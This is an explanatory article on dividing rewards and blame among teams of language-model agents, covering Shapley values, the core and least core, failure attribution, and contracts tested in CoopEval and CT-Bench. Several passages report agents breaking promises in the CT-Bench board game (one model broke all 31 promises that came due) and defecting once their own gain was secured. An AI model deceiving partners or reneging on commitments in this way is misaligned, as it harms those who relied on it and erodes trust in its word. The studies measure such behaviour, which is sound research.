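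Asking a model to predict how a team would have done without one of its agents takes much less computation than rerunning the task, but it is also much less reliable. On the Minecraft tasks, Lu and colleagues compared a model's predictions with real reruns for every possible team. The predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model expected success when the real team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. If the model overestimates how well a team would do without its planner, the planner gets too little credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, recommends labelling scores based on such predictions as relative to the model that produced them, unless someone has checked them against real reruns.

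Some designers replace the absent agent with a stand-in so that the system can still run, but this affects the measured contributions. If a basic planner produces a usable plan half the time, a team with a coder but no real planner is worth 6 on average. The planner's Shapley value then falls from 8 to 4, and each coder's rises from 2 to 4. Yang and colleagues warn that a very weak stand-in makes specialists look too valuable. Lu and colleagues found a similar effect in Minecraft teams with a coordinator, where removing agents concentrated the credit on a few roles, while switching them to a weaker model spread it much more evenly. Agents with different owners should therefore agree on the stand-in before the task, because it can change their payments as much as the choice of formula can.

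Measuring each agent's contribution also requires agreement on what counts as success. In a medical system that Lu and colleagues examined, some agents that made diagnoses more accurate also lowered the system's ethics score.

### Reading contributions from a single run

Jiang and colleagues try to avoid reruns by having a model analyse the record. Their method, SLIC, traces each item that earned points back through the messages to find which agents it depended on, then calculates Shapley values from those dependencies. If the record shows that the program needed the planner and either coder, the result is 8, 2 and 2, as before. But if the final program used only A's code, the record shows that the planner and A were enough, so the method gives 6, 6 and 0, and B gets no credit for having been available as a backup.

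The researchers tested the method on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the system combined their answers. This let the researchers score every possible team without any agent changing its answer. The error in the table is the total difference from the exact Shapley values, in points on the scoring scheme.

| Method | Scorings per question | Rank correlation with exact values | Error |
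|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0.575 | 15.1 |
| A model estimates the shares directly | 1 | 0.479 | 12.9 |
| SLIC | 1 | 0.814 | 6.6 |

SLIC was clearly the best of the methods that take little computation, although its rank correlation fell to 0.665 with four agents, where an exact calculation needs 15 scorings. The test was also easy, because its agents did not respond to one another as agents in most real teams do. And the researchers excluded items that their judge, also a language model, scored inconsistently. When they scored 206 items three times each, the judge's scores for the full team varied on 5% of items, and its scores for at least one smaller team varied on 22%. Any method that relies on such a judge will pass some of this noise on to the shares.

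### Subtracting what each agent costs

An agent can contribute a lot and still not be worth its running costs. Eslami therefore calculates Shapley values from a group's reward minus the costs of its members. Because Shapley values are additive, each agent's credit is its ordinary Shapley value minus its own cost. If each of the three agents costs 3 to run, the planner's credit is 8 − 3 = 5 and each coder's is 2 − 3 = −1. These credits add up to 3, the team's reward after costs.

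The negative credits indicate that the team has too many coders. Dropping one raises the team's gain to 6, with 3 for the planner and 3 for the remaining coder. But a designer who dropped every agent with a negative credit would lose both coders and the whole reward, so removing one agent at a time and recalculating is safer.

If the owners have already paid the running costs, paying out the net credits of 5, −1 and −1 would charge them twice and leave 9 of the customer's 12 undistributed. The team should either pay the ordinary Shapley values or reimburse the costs first and then pay the net credits.

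### Agents that make the result worse

An agent can have a negative Shapley value even if it costs nothing. Suppose a planner and one coder would earn 12 without a reviewer, but the reviewer introduces a bug and the customer pays only 9. The reviewer lowers the payment only if it arrives last, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value is −3/3 = −1. The planner and the coder get 5 each.

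Negative contributions may be common. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) replaced the model behind each of four components in a workflow and calculated how each replacement affected accuracy. In an online shopping task, one component had a negative value with eight of the nine replacement models, meaning that the replacement lowered accuracy on average. All of these models are now old.

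The team can charge the reviewer 1 only if it has a deposit or some other hold on the reviewer's money. Otherwise, the reviewer gets nothing and the other two split the 9, for 4.5 each. Each would have earned 6 without the reviewer, so a negative value is more useful as a reason to change the team than as a way to raise money.

### Dividing the blame for a failed task

When a task earns nothing, the agents' Shapley values add up to zero. Yang and colleagues argue that this blurs responsibility and could penalise agents that tried to repair the damage. Shapley values can still identify an agent that ruined good work. If the reviewer introduces a bug and the customer pays nothing as a result, the values are 2 for the planner, 2 for the coder and −4 for the reviewer. But if the coder neglects its job and the program never works, the team earns nothing with or without the coder, so everyone's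 value is zero. The calculation compares results with and without each agent, which doesn't show what an agent could have achieved by working properly.

Assigning blame therefore requires comparing what each agent did with what it should have done. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) blames the agent that acted at the first step after which failure was inevitable. These definitions can assign blame to different agents. Suppose a planner misreads the customer's request, a coder follows the plan exactly, and a tester approves the program without checking it. The planner is to blame under the first definition, but the tester is to blame under the second because it could still have prevented the failure.

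*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps can be decisive but follows the convention of choosing the earliest. That is useful for debugging but seems an unfair basis for dividing a reward, because the tester gets no blame. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents in one failure, but identifying them doesn't determine how large each agent's share of the penalty should be.

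The Shapley formula can divide the blame if v(S) is what the customer would have paid had the agents in S done their jobs properly. Correcting the planner, the tester or both would have earned 12, and correcting the coder alone would have earned nothing. The planner and the tester are then responsible for 6 each and the coder for 0. Lu and colleagues' framework allows this calculation, since it can measure the effect of improving an agent as well as removing it. Deciding what proper work would have looked like is difficult, though easier for a tester with a checklist than for a planner.

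Yang and colleagues propose instead to search the record for the first error. A judge checks whether the team was still on track halfway through, then repeats the check on the half that contains the error, so 64 messages need about six checks. Messages after the error can still earn credit if they try to repair it. But the search can miss the first error if the team repairs it and later makes another, because a check made between the repair and the second error would find nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues present theory but no experiments, and their method produces training examples rather than reward amounts.

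Searching for faulty messages can also miss agents whose fault was what they left unsaid. In one of Jiang and colleagues' medical cases, the scoring scheme deducted 9 points because the answer did not clearly oppose cannabinoid patches. None of the three agents had opposed them, so all three were at fault, but SLIC put the whole penalty on the one agent that had discussed the weak evidence and urged caution.

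An agent's credit is also a poor guide to the damage it could do. Jiang and colleagues built a workflow in which a final agent only merged and formatted the others' work. That agent received very little credit, but the system's score dropped sharply when they corrupted it. Rewarding it strictly by contribution would give it little reason to be careful.

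## Choosing between a fair division and one that no group would leave

A designer who has measured contributions still has to choose a rule for turning them into shares. In the earlier example, a planner and two interchangeable coders earn 12 if the planner and at least one coder do their jobs. The last column of the table shows the most that the planner and one coder could together gain by leaving and selling the program themselves.

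| Rule | Planner | Coder A | Coder B | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| In proportion to lines written | 0.6 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Core | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal shares reward taking part. They are easy to explain and need no measurement, but they ignore how hard an agent would be to replace. Proportional shares pay everyone the same rate for each unit of work, so their fairness depends on the choice of unit. (Xu and colleagues use "proportional fairness" to mean something different, the outcome with the largest sum of the logarithms of everyone's payoffs. For a fixed sum of money, that outcome is equal shares.) The Shapley value pays each agent its average marginal contribution. A division in the core pays every group at least what the group could earn alone, so an agent's share depends on its bargaining position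 rather than on what it deserves.

### What the core requires

Let xᵢ be agent i's share and v(S), as before, the coalition value of a group S. A division is in the core if the shares of the whole team N add up to the reward,

Σ xᵢ = v(N),

and if, for every group S, the shares of its members satisfy

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S).

The second condition applies to single agents and to larger groups. The Shapley division fails it, because the planner and coder A together receive 10 but could earn 12 without coder B. They could leave, with the planner taking 9 and coder A taking 3. Coder B would then have nothing, so it might offer to do A's job for 2. A could then ask for only 1, and the bidding would go on until the coders were working for nothing.

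The inequalities lead to the same result. The planner and A must together receive all 12, as must the planner and B, so neither B nor A can receive anything. The only division in the core is (12, 0, 0).

This outcome is typical of tasks that either succeed or fail. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) points out that for such tasks, the core contains a division only if some agent belongs to every group that can succeed. The whole reward then goes to those agents, and everyone else gets nothing. Many jobs for AI agents are pass-or-fail, so a designer who insists on a division in the core will often get an extreme one or none.

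### What happens when a coder quits

The division (12, 0, 0) is stable only in the sense that no group can earn more by leaving. The coders lose nothing by quitting, and they gain if the work costs them anything. Even if the team reimbursed those costs, the coders would have no reason to prefer this job to doing nothing.

If coder B quits, the planner and coder A need each other. The core then contains every division of the 12 between them, and the Shapley value gives each of them 6. The planner was assured of all 12 only while it had a spare coder, and it gave that coder nothing. A planner that expects to get 6 after a departure would do better to offer each coder 1 and keep 10. That division is slightly outside the core, since the planner and one coder could gain 1 by leaving, but even a small loss from switching would be enough to keep the team together.

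The Shapley division has a different weakness, which is that the coders can gain by making a deal with each other. If B quits, the planner's share falls from 8 to 6 and A's rises from 2 to 6. A could therefore pay B 3 to quit, leaving both coders with 3 instead of 2. Checking the core doesn't reveal this, because the check covers only what a group could earn after leaving, and the coders can earn nothing without the planner. The coders also gain if a single company owns both and the designer counts it as one player. The company's Shapley value is then 6, compared with a total of 4 for the coders counted separately. It usually makes sense to count owners rather than agents, since owners decide who leaves.

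### When every division gives someone a reason to leave

Suppose that any two of three agents can do a job worth 12 and the third adds nothing. Each pair must then receive at least 12, or it would do better by leaving. Adding the three conditions counts every agent's share twice, so the shares must total at least half of 36, or 18. The team has only 12 to divide, so the core is empty.

The agents could keep changing partners, because whichever one is left out can always offer one of the others more than it is getting. For example, A and B might agree to take 6 each. C can then offer A 7 and keep 5. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C 6 and keeps 6.

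The least core is the usual fallback. It consists of the divisions that work with the smallest possible shortfall ε, where every group must receive

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) − ε.

In this example, adding up the conditions for the three pairs gives 24 ≥ 36 − 3ε, so ε is at least 4. The only division that achieves ε = 4 gives each agent 4, so each pair receives 8, which is 4 less than the 12 it could earn.

If leaving costs a group at least the shortfall ε, in lost deposits, termination fees or the trouble of finding a new customer, no group gains by leaving. The three agents need an exit cost of 4. The planner's team needs an exit cost of only 2 to make the Shapley division stable, which may be reasonable if it means the coders are paid something.

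### When the Shapley division is also stable

Fairness and stability don't always conflict. A game is convex if, for any two groups S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 that the Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify dividing rewards by contribution.

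For example, suppose a customer pays 6 for an untested program and 12 for a tested one, and both programs require a planner and a coder. The tester adds 6 if it joins the team last and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 2, and the planner and coder get 5 each. Together the planner and coder receive 10, but they could earn only 6 without the tester, so they stay.

In a convex game, the Shapley division is in the core. It is the average, over all orders in which the agents could join, of the divisions that pay each agent what it adds on arrival. In any one order, when a member of a group S joins, the team already includes the members of S that came earlier, and perhaps other agents too. Because the game is convex, the newcomer adds at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members alone. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) in total, so the division for that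 order is in the core. An average of core divisions satisfies the same inequalities, so the Shapley division does too.

A natural compromise is to split half the reward equally and half by Shapley value. This mixture is not always in the core of a convex game, although Ding and colleagues, who use it, claim that it is. Suppose one agent earns 10 alone, another earns nothing alone, and the two earn 12 together. Their Shapley shares are 11 and 1. The mixture gives the first agent 3 + 5.5 = 8.5, which is less than the 10 it could earn alone.

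Teams of AI agents usually fail the condition simply because their skills overlap, as Eslami explains. Once one agent can search the web, a second search agent adds less than the first did. Returns then fall as the team grows, which is the opposite of convexity. In the planner's team, coder A adds 12 to the planner alone but nothing to the planner and coder B together.

Eslami leaves open whether a team with diminishing returns throughout can have a division in the core. It can only if the agents' skills don't overlap at all. Each agent adds the most when it is the only one, so the agents' solo earnings add up to more than the team's reward, but a division in the core must pay each agent at least its solo earnings. Two researchers who could earn 8 each alone and 10 together would need 16, which no rule can provide. If each really could earn 8 elsewhere, they should work separately.

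### The case for the least core

Harris and colleagues argue for the least core in a related setting, where a language model answers a question using documents from several creators and the platform wants to share the proceeds among them. They object to the Shapley value mainly because it doesn't account for whether a group of creators would do better by withdrawing. The least core minimizes the largest incentive any group has to withdraw. If several divisions do this equally well and the designer chooses the most equal one, the method also keeps all the defining properties of the Shapley value except additivity.

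Finding the least core means solving a linear program with one inequality for each group. With 32 documents there are more than four billion groups, so Harris and colleagues add the inequalities a few at a time. The planner's team shows how this works:

1. Start with the condition that nobody gets less than zero. The most equal division is (4, 4, 4).
2. Look for an underpaid group. The planner and coder A hold 8 and could earn 12, so add their inequality. The new division is (6, 6, 0).
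3. Look again. The planner and coder B hold 6 and could earn 12. Adding their inequality gives (12, 0, 0).
4. No group is underpaid any more, so stop.

In the experiment, a group of documents was worth 1 if Gemini 3 Flash could answer the question from those documents alone, and 0 otherwise. Sampling 4,096 groups at random took 8,192 model calls. Adding inequalities step by step gave similar or better stability with 3 to 17 times fewer calls. The fastest versions asked the model to guess which groups were underpaid and typically needed 64 to 145 calls, but their divisions were often less stable. They also gave nothing to as many as 47% of the documents labelled as sufficient on their own to answer the question.

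The savings are useful, but the divisions weren't very stable. Even with the slower step-by-step method, 1% of the groups were typically short by at least 64% of the reward on a public benchmark and 47% on the researchers' own set of questions. Much of this is due to the tasks. If two documents can each answer the question alone, each can claim the whole reward, and the best possible division leaves both half short. Even the most stable division available can therefore give many groups a strong reason to leave. The experiment also didn't test whether creators would withdraw, since none of them made that choice.

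### The case for keeping the Shapley value

Choosing a division in the core guards against departures that may never happen. Rerunning a task without coder B shows that the planner and coder A could have written the program, but it doesn't show that the customer would have bought it from them. If the customer deals only with the full team, every smaller group earns nothing by leaving, and any division without negative shares is in the core, including the Shapley division. A designer therefore needs to know both what the team would have earned without certain agents, which measures contribution, and what a group could earn elsewhere, which determines whether it will leave.

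The Shapley value also gives backup agents a share of the reward. Coder B may look redundant in a successful run, but it protects the customer if coder A fails. A division that gives B nothing will eventually leave the team without a backup.

Additivity, the property that the least core lacks, matters when a team does several jobs. Suppose a team does two jobs worth 12 each. The planner can do the first with either coder, but the second only with coder A. Under the least core with the most equal tie-break, the agents' total shares depend on whether the jobs are invoiced separately or together.

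| Rule | Two invoices | One invoice for 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Least core | (18, 6, 0) | (12, 12, 0) |
| Shapley value | (14, 8, 2) | (14, 8, 2) |

Coder A's owner gains 6 from a combined invoice, at the planner's expense. The Shapley value removes this reason to argue about paperwork.

Neither the least core nor the Shapley value protects a team from bad estimates. Harris and colleagues show that misjudging a tiny fraction of groups can greatly change the least core. Suppose a team has ten agents, of whom the first five can do a job together and the other five contribute nothing. If a judge wrongly believes that the second five could also do the job alone, it misjudges only 31 of the 1,024 possible groups, but the least core then gives half the reward to the agents that contribute nothing. The Shapley value does the same, because the two sets of five look identical in the judge's estimates.

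### Evidence from teams of language models

Some teams earn less than one member would alone, and no division of the reward can fix that. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. Each model saw only part of the puzzle, so the two had to exchange messages to solve it. A capable model could solve most of these puzzles alone when it saw the whole puzzle. The table shows what happened when GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, started the conversation with a stronger partner. Scores run from 0 to 1.

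| Stronger model | Its own value | Pair's score | Its Shapley share | Nano's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.756 | 0.668 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.732 | 0.624 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.718 | 0.584 | 0.134 |

Nano's own value was 0.352, so GPT-5 and nano would need to produce 1.284 together to match their separate values, but they produced 0.756. GPT-5 would be worse off staying even if it received the whole reward. The least core and the Shapley value give the same division here, because with two agents both rules leave each agent the same amount below its own value, in this case 0.264.

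These figures probably understate the loss, because Sun and colleagues based each model's own value on its score when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5 scored 0.994 when it worked alone with the whole puzzle.

The sensible response is to give the whole job to the stronger model or to improve how the two work together. When Sun and colleagues gave a single model both partial views, it scored nearly as well as with the complete puzzle, so most of the pairs' loss came from their conversation. When they instructed pairs of identical models to cite sources, ask the partner for missing facts, combine both views and recheck the answer, the pairs recovered about 38% of the lost score.

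However, the puzzles were designed so that one model could solve them, which left little for a partner to add. The comparison also assumes the stronger model could see the whole puzzle. If another company's agent holds half the information and won't release it, GPT-5 cannot earn 0.932 by leaving, and the two may have good reason to stay together. Buying the information might still be better than working with the other agent.

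Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied whether language models settle into stable groups. Six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. The researchers assumed each team would split its value equally. In each round, one agent could move, and a grouping counted as stable if no agent said it preferred another team or working alone. When asked directly about their preferences, the agents reached a stable grouping in 41.8% of 400 runs. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led them through each team's skills, likely performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%.

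These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. A larger problem is that, by the study's own formula, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and less than 0.2 in any team, so agents that followed their payoffs would have broken up every team. The percentages therefore measure how consistently the models stated a preference, and are only weak evidence of whether the division gave anyone a reason to stay. With the better prompt, the chance of getting the same answer to a repeated question rose from 64% to 86%.

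Guo and colleagues also checked only whether individual agents wanted to move, while the core concerns groups that leave together. Neither study both offered agents different divisions and let groups leave, so neither shows whether a Shapley division would cause language-model agents to leave.

### Rewards that can be copied

Everything so far assumes that one agent's gain is another's loss. That isn't true if the reward is a dataset or a trained model, because every member can have a copy. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, propose a rule for this case. At least one member receives the full value, and the others may receive less, for instance through restricted access. Any two members must gain equally from each other's presence:

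(i's reward with j in the team) − (i's reward without j) = (j's reward with i in the team) − (j's reward without i).

Suppose two hospitals pool their data. The first could train a model worth 4 alone, the second could train one worth 2 alone, and together they can train one worth 7. The first hospital gets the full model, a gain of 3. The second must also gain 3, so it gets a version worth 5. The rewards add up to 12, more than the model's value of 7, because both hospitals use it.

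For larger teams, the method calculates rewards for all pairs, then for all groups of three, and so on. Filter and colleagues prove that exactly one set of rewards satisfies their conditions if adding a member never lowers a group's value. Every member does at least as well as it would alone.

The Shapley value already balances gains in this way when the reward is money. In the planner's team, the planner gets 8 with coder A and 6 without, and A gets 2 with the planner and 0 without, so each gains 2 from the other's presence.

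When the reward can be copied, the same principle can be surprisingly harsh. Suppose that a planner and two coders write a program for their own use, worth 12 to each of them. The rule gives the planner a full copy and the coders nothing, because the planner gains nothing from a second coder and so owes neither coder anything. Yet giving the coders copies would leave nobody worse off. The rule also doesn't keep groups from leaving. The planner and one coder could leave together and each have a full copy, which would be much better for the coder and no worse for the planner.

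### Which rule suits which team

A designer who has measured every group's value to calculate exact Shapley shares can test those shares for stability without further runs. The designer finds the group whose members' combined shares fall furthest short of its value, then compares that shortfall with what leaving would cost the group. If the group would lose the customer by leaving, its value should be what it could earn elsewhere. Each agent's share must also cover its cost of working, which none of these rules guarantees. An owner who keeps part of the reward can use a no-envy contract instead.

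| Team | Division to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents add more as the team grows | Shapley value | That returns really do rise, since overlapping skills reverse them |
| One agent is essential and the others are replaceable | Shapley value, if leaving costs more than the shortfall; otherwise most of the reward to the essential agent and a small payment to each of the others | Whether the replaceable agents could gain by paying one another to quit |
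| Any of several small groups could do the job | Least core, after removing agents that the team doesn't need as backup | Whether the remaining shortfall is too large for exit costs to cover |
| Groups cannot take the work or the customer elsewhere | Shapley value | Whether single agents would still rather do nothing |
| Groups have other buyers and can leave easily | Core, or least core if the core is empty | Whether the division pays nothing to an agent that the team will need later |
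| Contributions are similar, or measuring them would cost too much | Equal shares | Whether the strongest agent could earn more alone |
| The team earns less than its best member would alone | None | Whether better communication would close the gap; if not, use the best member alone |
| Every member can use a copy of the result | Equal gains for each pair, or full copies for everyone if nobody would then stop contributing | Whether a group could leave and make its own copy |

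## Agreeing on the division in advance and enforcing it

A division rule affects the agents' work only if they believe someone will carry it out. Suppose a coder can write a program at a cost of 4, and the customer will pay 12 into a planner's account. The planner promises to give the coder half.

1. The coder decides whether to write the program.
2. If it does, the customer pays 12, and the planner either passes on 6 or keeps everything.

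By the second step the work is finished, so the planner gains 6 by not paying the coder. A coder that foresees this expects to lose 4 by working, so it doesn't start. Both then get nothing, whereas if the coder had worked and the planner had paid as promised, the planner would have ended up with 6 and the coder with 2. Promising more doesn't help, because a planner that owes 9 gains 9 by not paying.

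Economists call this a hold-up problem. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compare it to paying a builder for a house that won't be ready for a year. They argue that promises from AI agents are especially weak because anyone can create or shut down an agent at will, so the agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. Discussing the job beforehand doesn't solve the problem. Tewolde and colleagues point out that non-binding talk doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent still gains more by defecting.

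### Contracts and one-sided promises

A contract replaces the promise with enforced payments that sum to zero. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other agent 2.

- **If the other agent cooperates**, cooperating pays 2 and defecting pays 3 − 2 = 1.
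- **If the other agent defects**, cooperating pays 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting pays 1, because the two fines cancel out.

Cooperating is now better in both cases, and when both agents cooperate, neither pays a fine. Any fine above 1 would work. Like the organiser's transfer in the public goods game, this contract needs someone who can see what each agent did.

Making promises binding isn't always enough if each agent writes its own. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which players make binding offers of payments before they play. They found that the outcome can be inefficient even if everyone knows all the payoffs and making offers costs nothing. A prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3 shows why:

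1. Suppose the agents' offers lead both to cooperate. They have 4 to share, so at least one of them, say A, gets no more than 2.
2. A could instead plan to defect and offer B 1.1 for cooperating anyway. B would get 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would cooperate.
3. A would then get 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4, which is more than 2. If any of B's own offers got in the way, A could cancel them by promising to pay the same amounts back.

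One agent therefore always prefers to defect and pay the other to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie for the claim that one-sided payments cannot achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but this argument depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets only 3, A would end up with 1.9 and has no reason to defect and pay. Neither player has a reason to do so in an example from Charness, Frechette and Qin's (2005) work on such payments. One player would get about 9 by defecting and paying its partner to cooperate, compared with 10 from mutual cooperation, and the other would get about 10, compared with 13.

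Requiring everyone to sign the same contract solves the problem, because A can no longer add a payment that B hasn't accepted. If both agents would defect and get 1 without a contract, each gains 1 by signing one that leads to mutual cooperation. But Tewolde and colleagues note that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, because signing achieves nothing if the other agent won't sign. Mutual consent also doesn't guarantee equal terms, since an agent that would otherwise get 1 gains by signing a contract that gives it 1.1 of the 4 points. *Internet of Agentic AI* requires each agent's share to cover at least its costs of communicating and working.

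### CoopEval: contracts against three alternatives

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways of sustaining cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The models played every possible match-up in the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game and two further games:

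- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Both do well by naming 5, but each gains by going one lower than the other, and this reasoning leads them both down to 2.
- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. A partner that keeps the returns on the larger investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

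The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see one another's recent actions.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see what each new partner did recently. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator with a published rule choose its action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone.
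- **Contracts.** A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a version and the players voted on which to use. The table gives average payoffs, and the headings show the payoffs if all players defect and if all cooperate. The last two columns put payoffs from all four games on a scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate).

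| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma (1 to 2) | Public goods (1 to 1.5) | Traveller's dilemma (2 to 5) | Trust game (4 to 10) | Overall | Overall after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
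| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The low scores without a mechanism reflect the defection described earlier. Contracts worked best overall, followed by mediation. Contracts had the largest advantage in the public goods game, where they recovered 88% of the possible gain and repetition recovered only 33%. One likely reason is that a player in that game can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. A contract fines only the free-rider. Repetition did best in the trust game, where most models had trouble writing a good contract. Between 50% and 67% of their proposals would have made cooperation stable, depending on the model, compared with 83% of Claude's.

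Game theory doesn't predict such large differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, given a high enough chance of further rounds and, for reputation, a full enough record. The differences came from how the models used the mechanisms. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so players gained little from a good record. The fuller record should have helped them distinguish free-riders from players that had defected to punish a free-rider, but it reduced cooperation further. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. With contracts, one good proposal was usually enough, because the other players voted for it and signed.

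The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to models that earn more. It starts with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of those with above-average payoffs. It could not cover reputation, where partners change every round. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated the more cooperative models. Cooperation became almost complete with repetition, mediation or contracts, as the models that cooperated badly were eliminated instead.

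This suggests that the mechanisms can survive competition between existing models. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, not how it behaved, so it does not cover a developer who trains a model to exploit contracts. Contracts can also hurt an agent that signs carelessly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied a lot between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice". Qwen's advantage disappeared once selection had left fewer generous partners.

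### CT-Bench: what a contract should cover

The players in CoopEval could count on every payment, because the game recorded each action and applied the contract automatically. Wyse and colleagues studied a harder case in CT-Bench, a board game in which players need help at different times. Two players cross a board of 16 tiles, and each step uses up a chip of the tile's colour. One player has 14 red chips and the other 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the goal. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

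In the main version, players cannot swap chips. One player can promise to use its chips for the other's later step, then refuse when the time comes. The planner and coder have the same problem. It is worst when one player controls the tiles next to the goal, because that player no longer needs its partner once it has secured its own route.

Before the game, players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

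- **Finishing points.** A player that reaches the goal passes an agreed number of its points, up to 20, to the other. Code makes the transfer after the game.
- **Listed tiles.** The players list which tiles each will pay for, and code takes the chip when the other player steps on one. A player that cannot pay scores zero.
- **Plain language.** The players negotiate over tiles in the same way, but the agreement remains a conversation. A judge model rereads it at each move to decide whether it covers that move.

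Six models, all now old, were told to be selfish and played against copies of themselves. They included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Inequality is the Gini coefficient of the players' scores, which runs from 0 when the scores are equal to 0.5 when one player gets everything. The last column covers the 40 boards that one player could finish without help and the other could not.

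| Contract | Joint reward (% of maximum) | Inequality | Both finished (%) | Promises broken (%) | Both beat their solo scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 0.18 | 60 | 32 | 0 |
| Finishing points | 78 | 0.17 | 62 | 30 | 10 |
| Listed tiles | 89 | 0.12 | 79 | 29 | 6 |
| Plain language | 75 | 0.21 | 57 | 33 | 9 |

Only the contract over listed tiles clearly raised the joint reward. It helped because the players had less need for promises outside the contract and made 38% fewer of them. The broken promises in the table are all of this kind, and the rate at which players broke them hardly changed.

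The finishing-points contract is the closest to post-task redistribution, and in theory it suits the unequal boards well. Suppose the stronger player can finish alone in six steps, which leaves it with 10 chips and a score of 70. The weaker player lacks one red chip and would get 0. If the stronger player pays for that tile, the scores become 65 and 75. Any transfer of more than 5 points to the stronger player then leaves both better off than without cooperation. In one negotiation, a copy of GPT-4.1 in the stronger position demanded 20 points and settled for 18, giving nothing in return. On the board above, that would produce scores of 83 and 57.

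Yet both players beat their solo scores on only 10% of the unequal boards, probably because the contract enforced the payment for finishing but not the promise of help needed to finish. The payment did make that promise somewhat more reliable. With a contract, players that controlled the tiles next to the goal broke 21% of their promises about those tiles, compared with 30% without one.

The weakness is clearer in games between different models. GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen broke all 31 promises that came due.

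| Contract | GPT-4.1's average score | Qwen's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Finishing points | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Plain language | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Listed tiles | 54.0 | 47.2 |

Qwen gained little by defecting, since it too scored far more when code enforced the help. A designer should therefore enforce the step at which an agent would be tempted to back out, as well as the final payment. Contracts matter less when there is no such step. When Wyse and colleagues let the players swap chips on the spot, a contract that listed tiles raised the joint reward only from 81% to 84%.

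On the unequal boards, where only the stronger player could finish alone, listing tiles raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and left the stronger player's about the same. In 49% of these contracts, the players agreed to pay for equal numbers of tiles, even though only one of them needed help. A stronger player that gains nothing has little reason to sign again, even if that split looks fair. The finishing-points contracts tended to be lopsided, with only one player receiving anything on 39% of the unequal boards.

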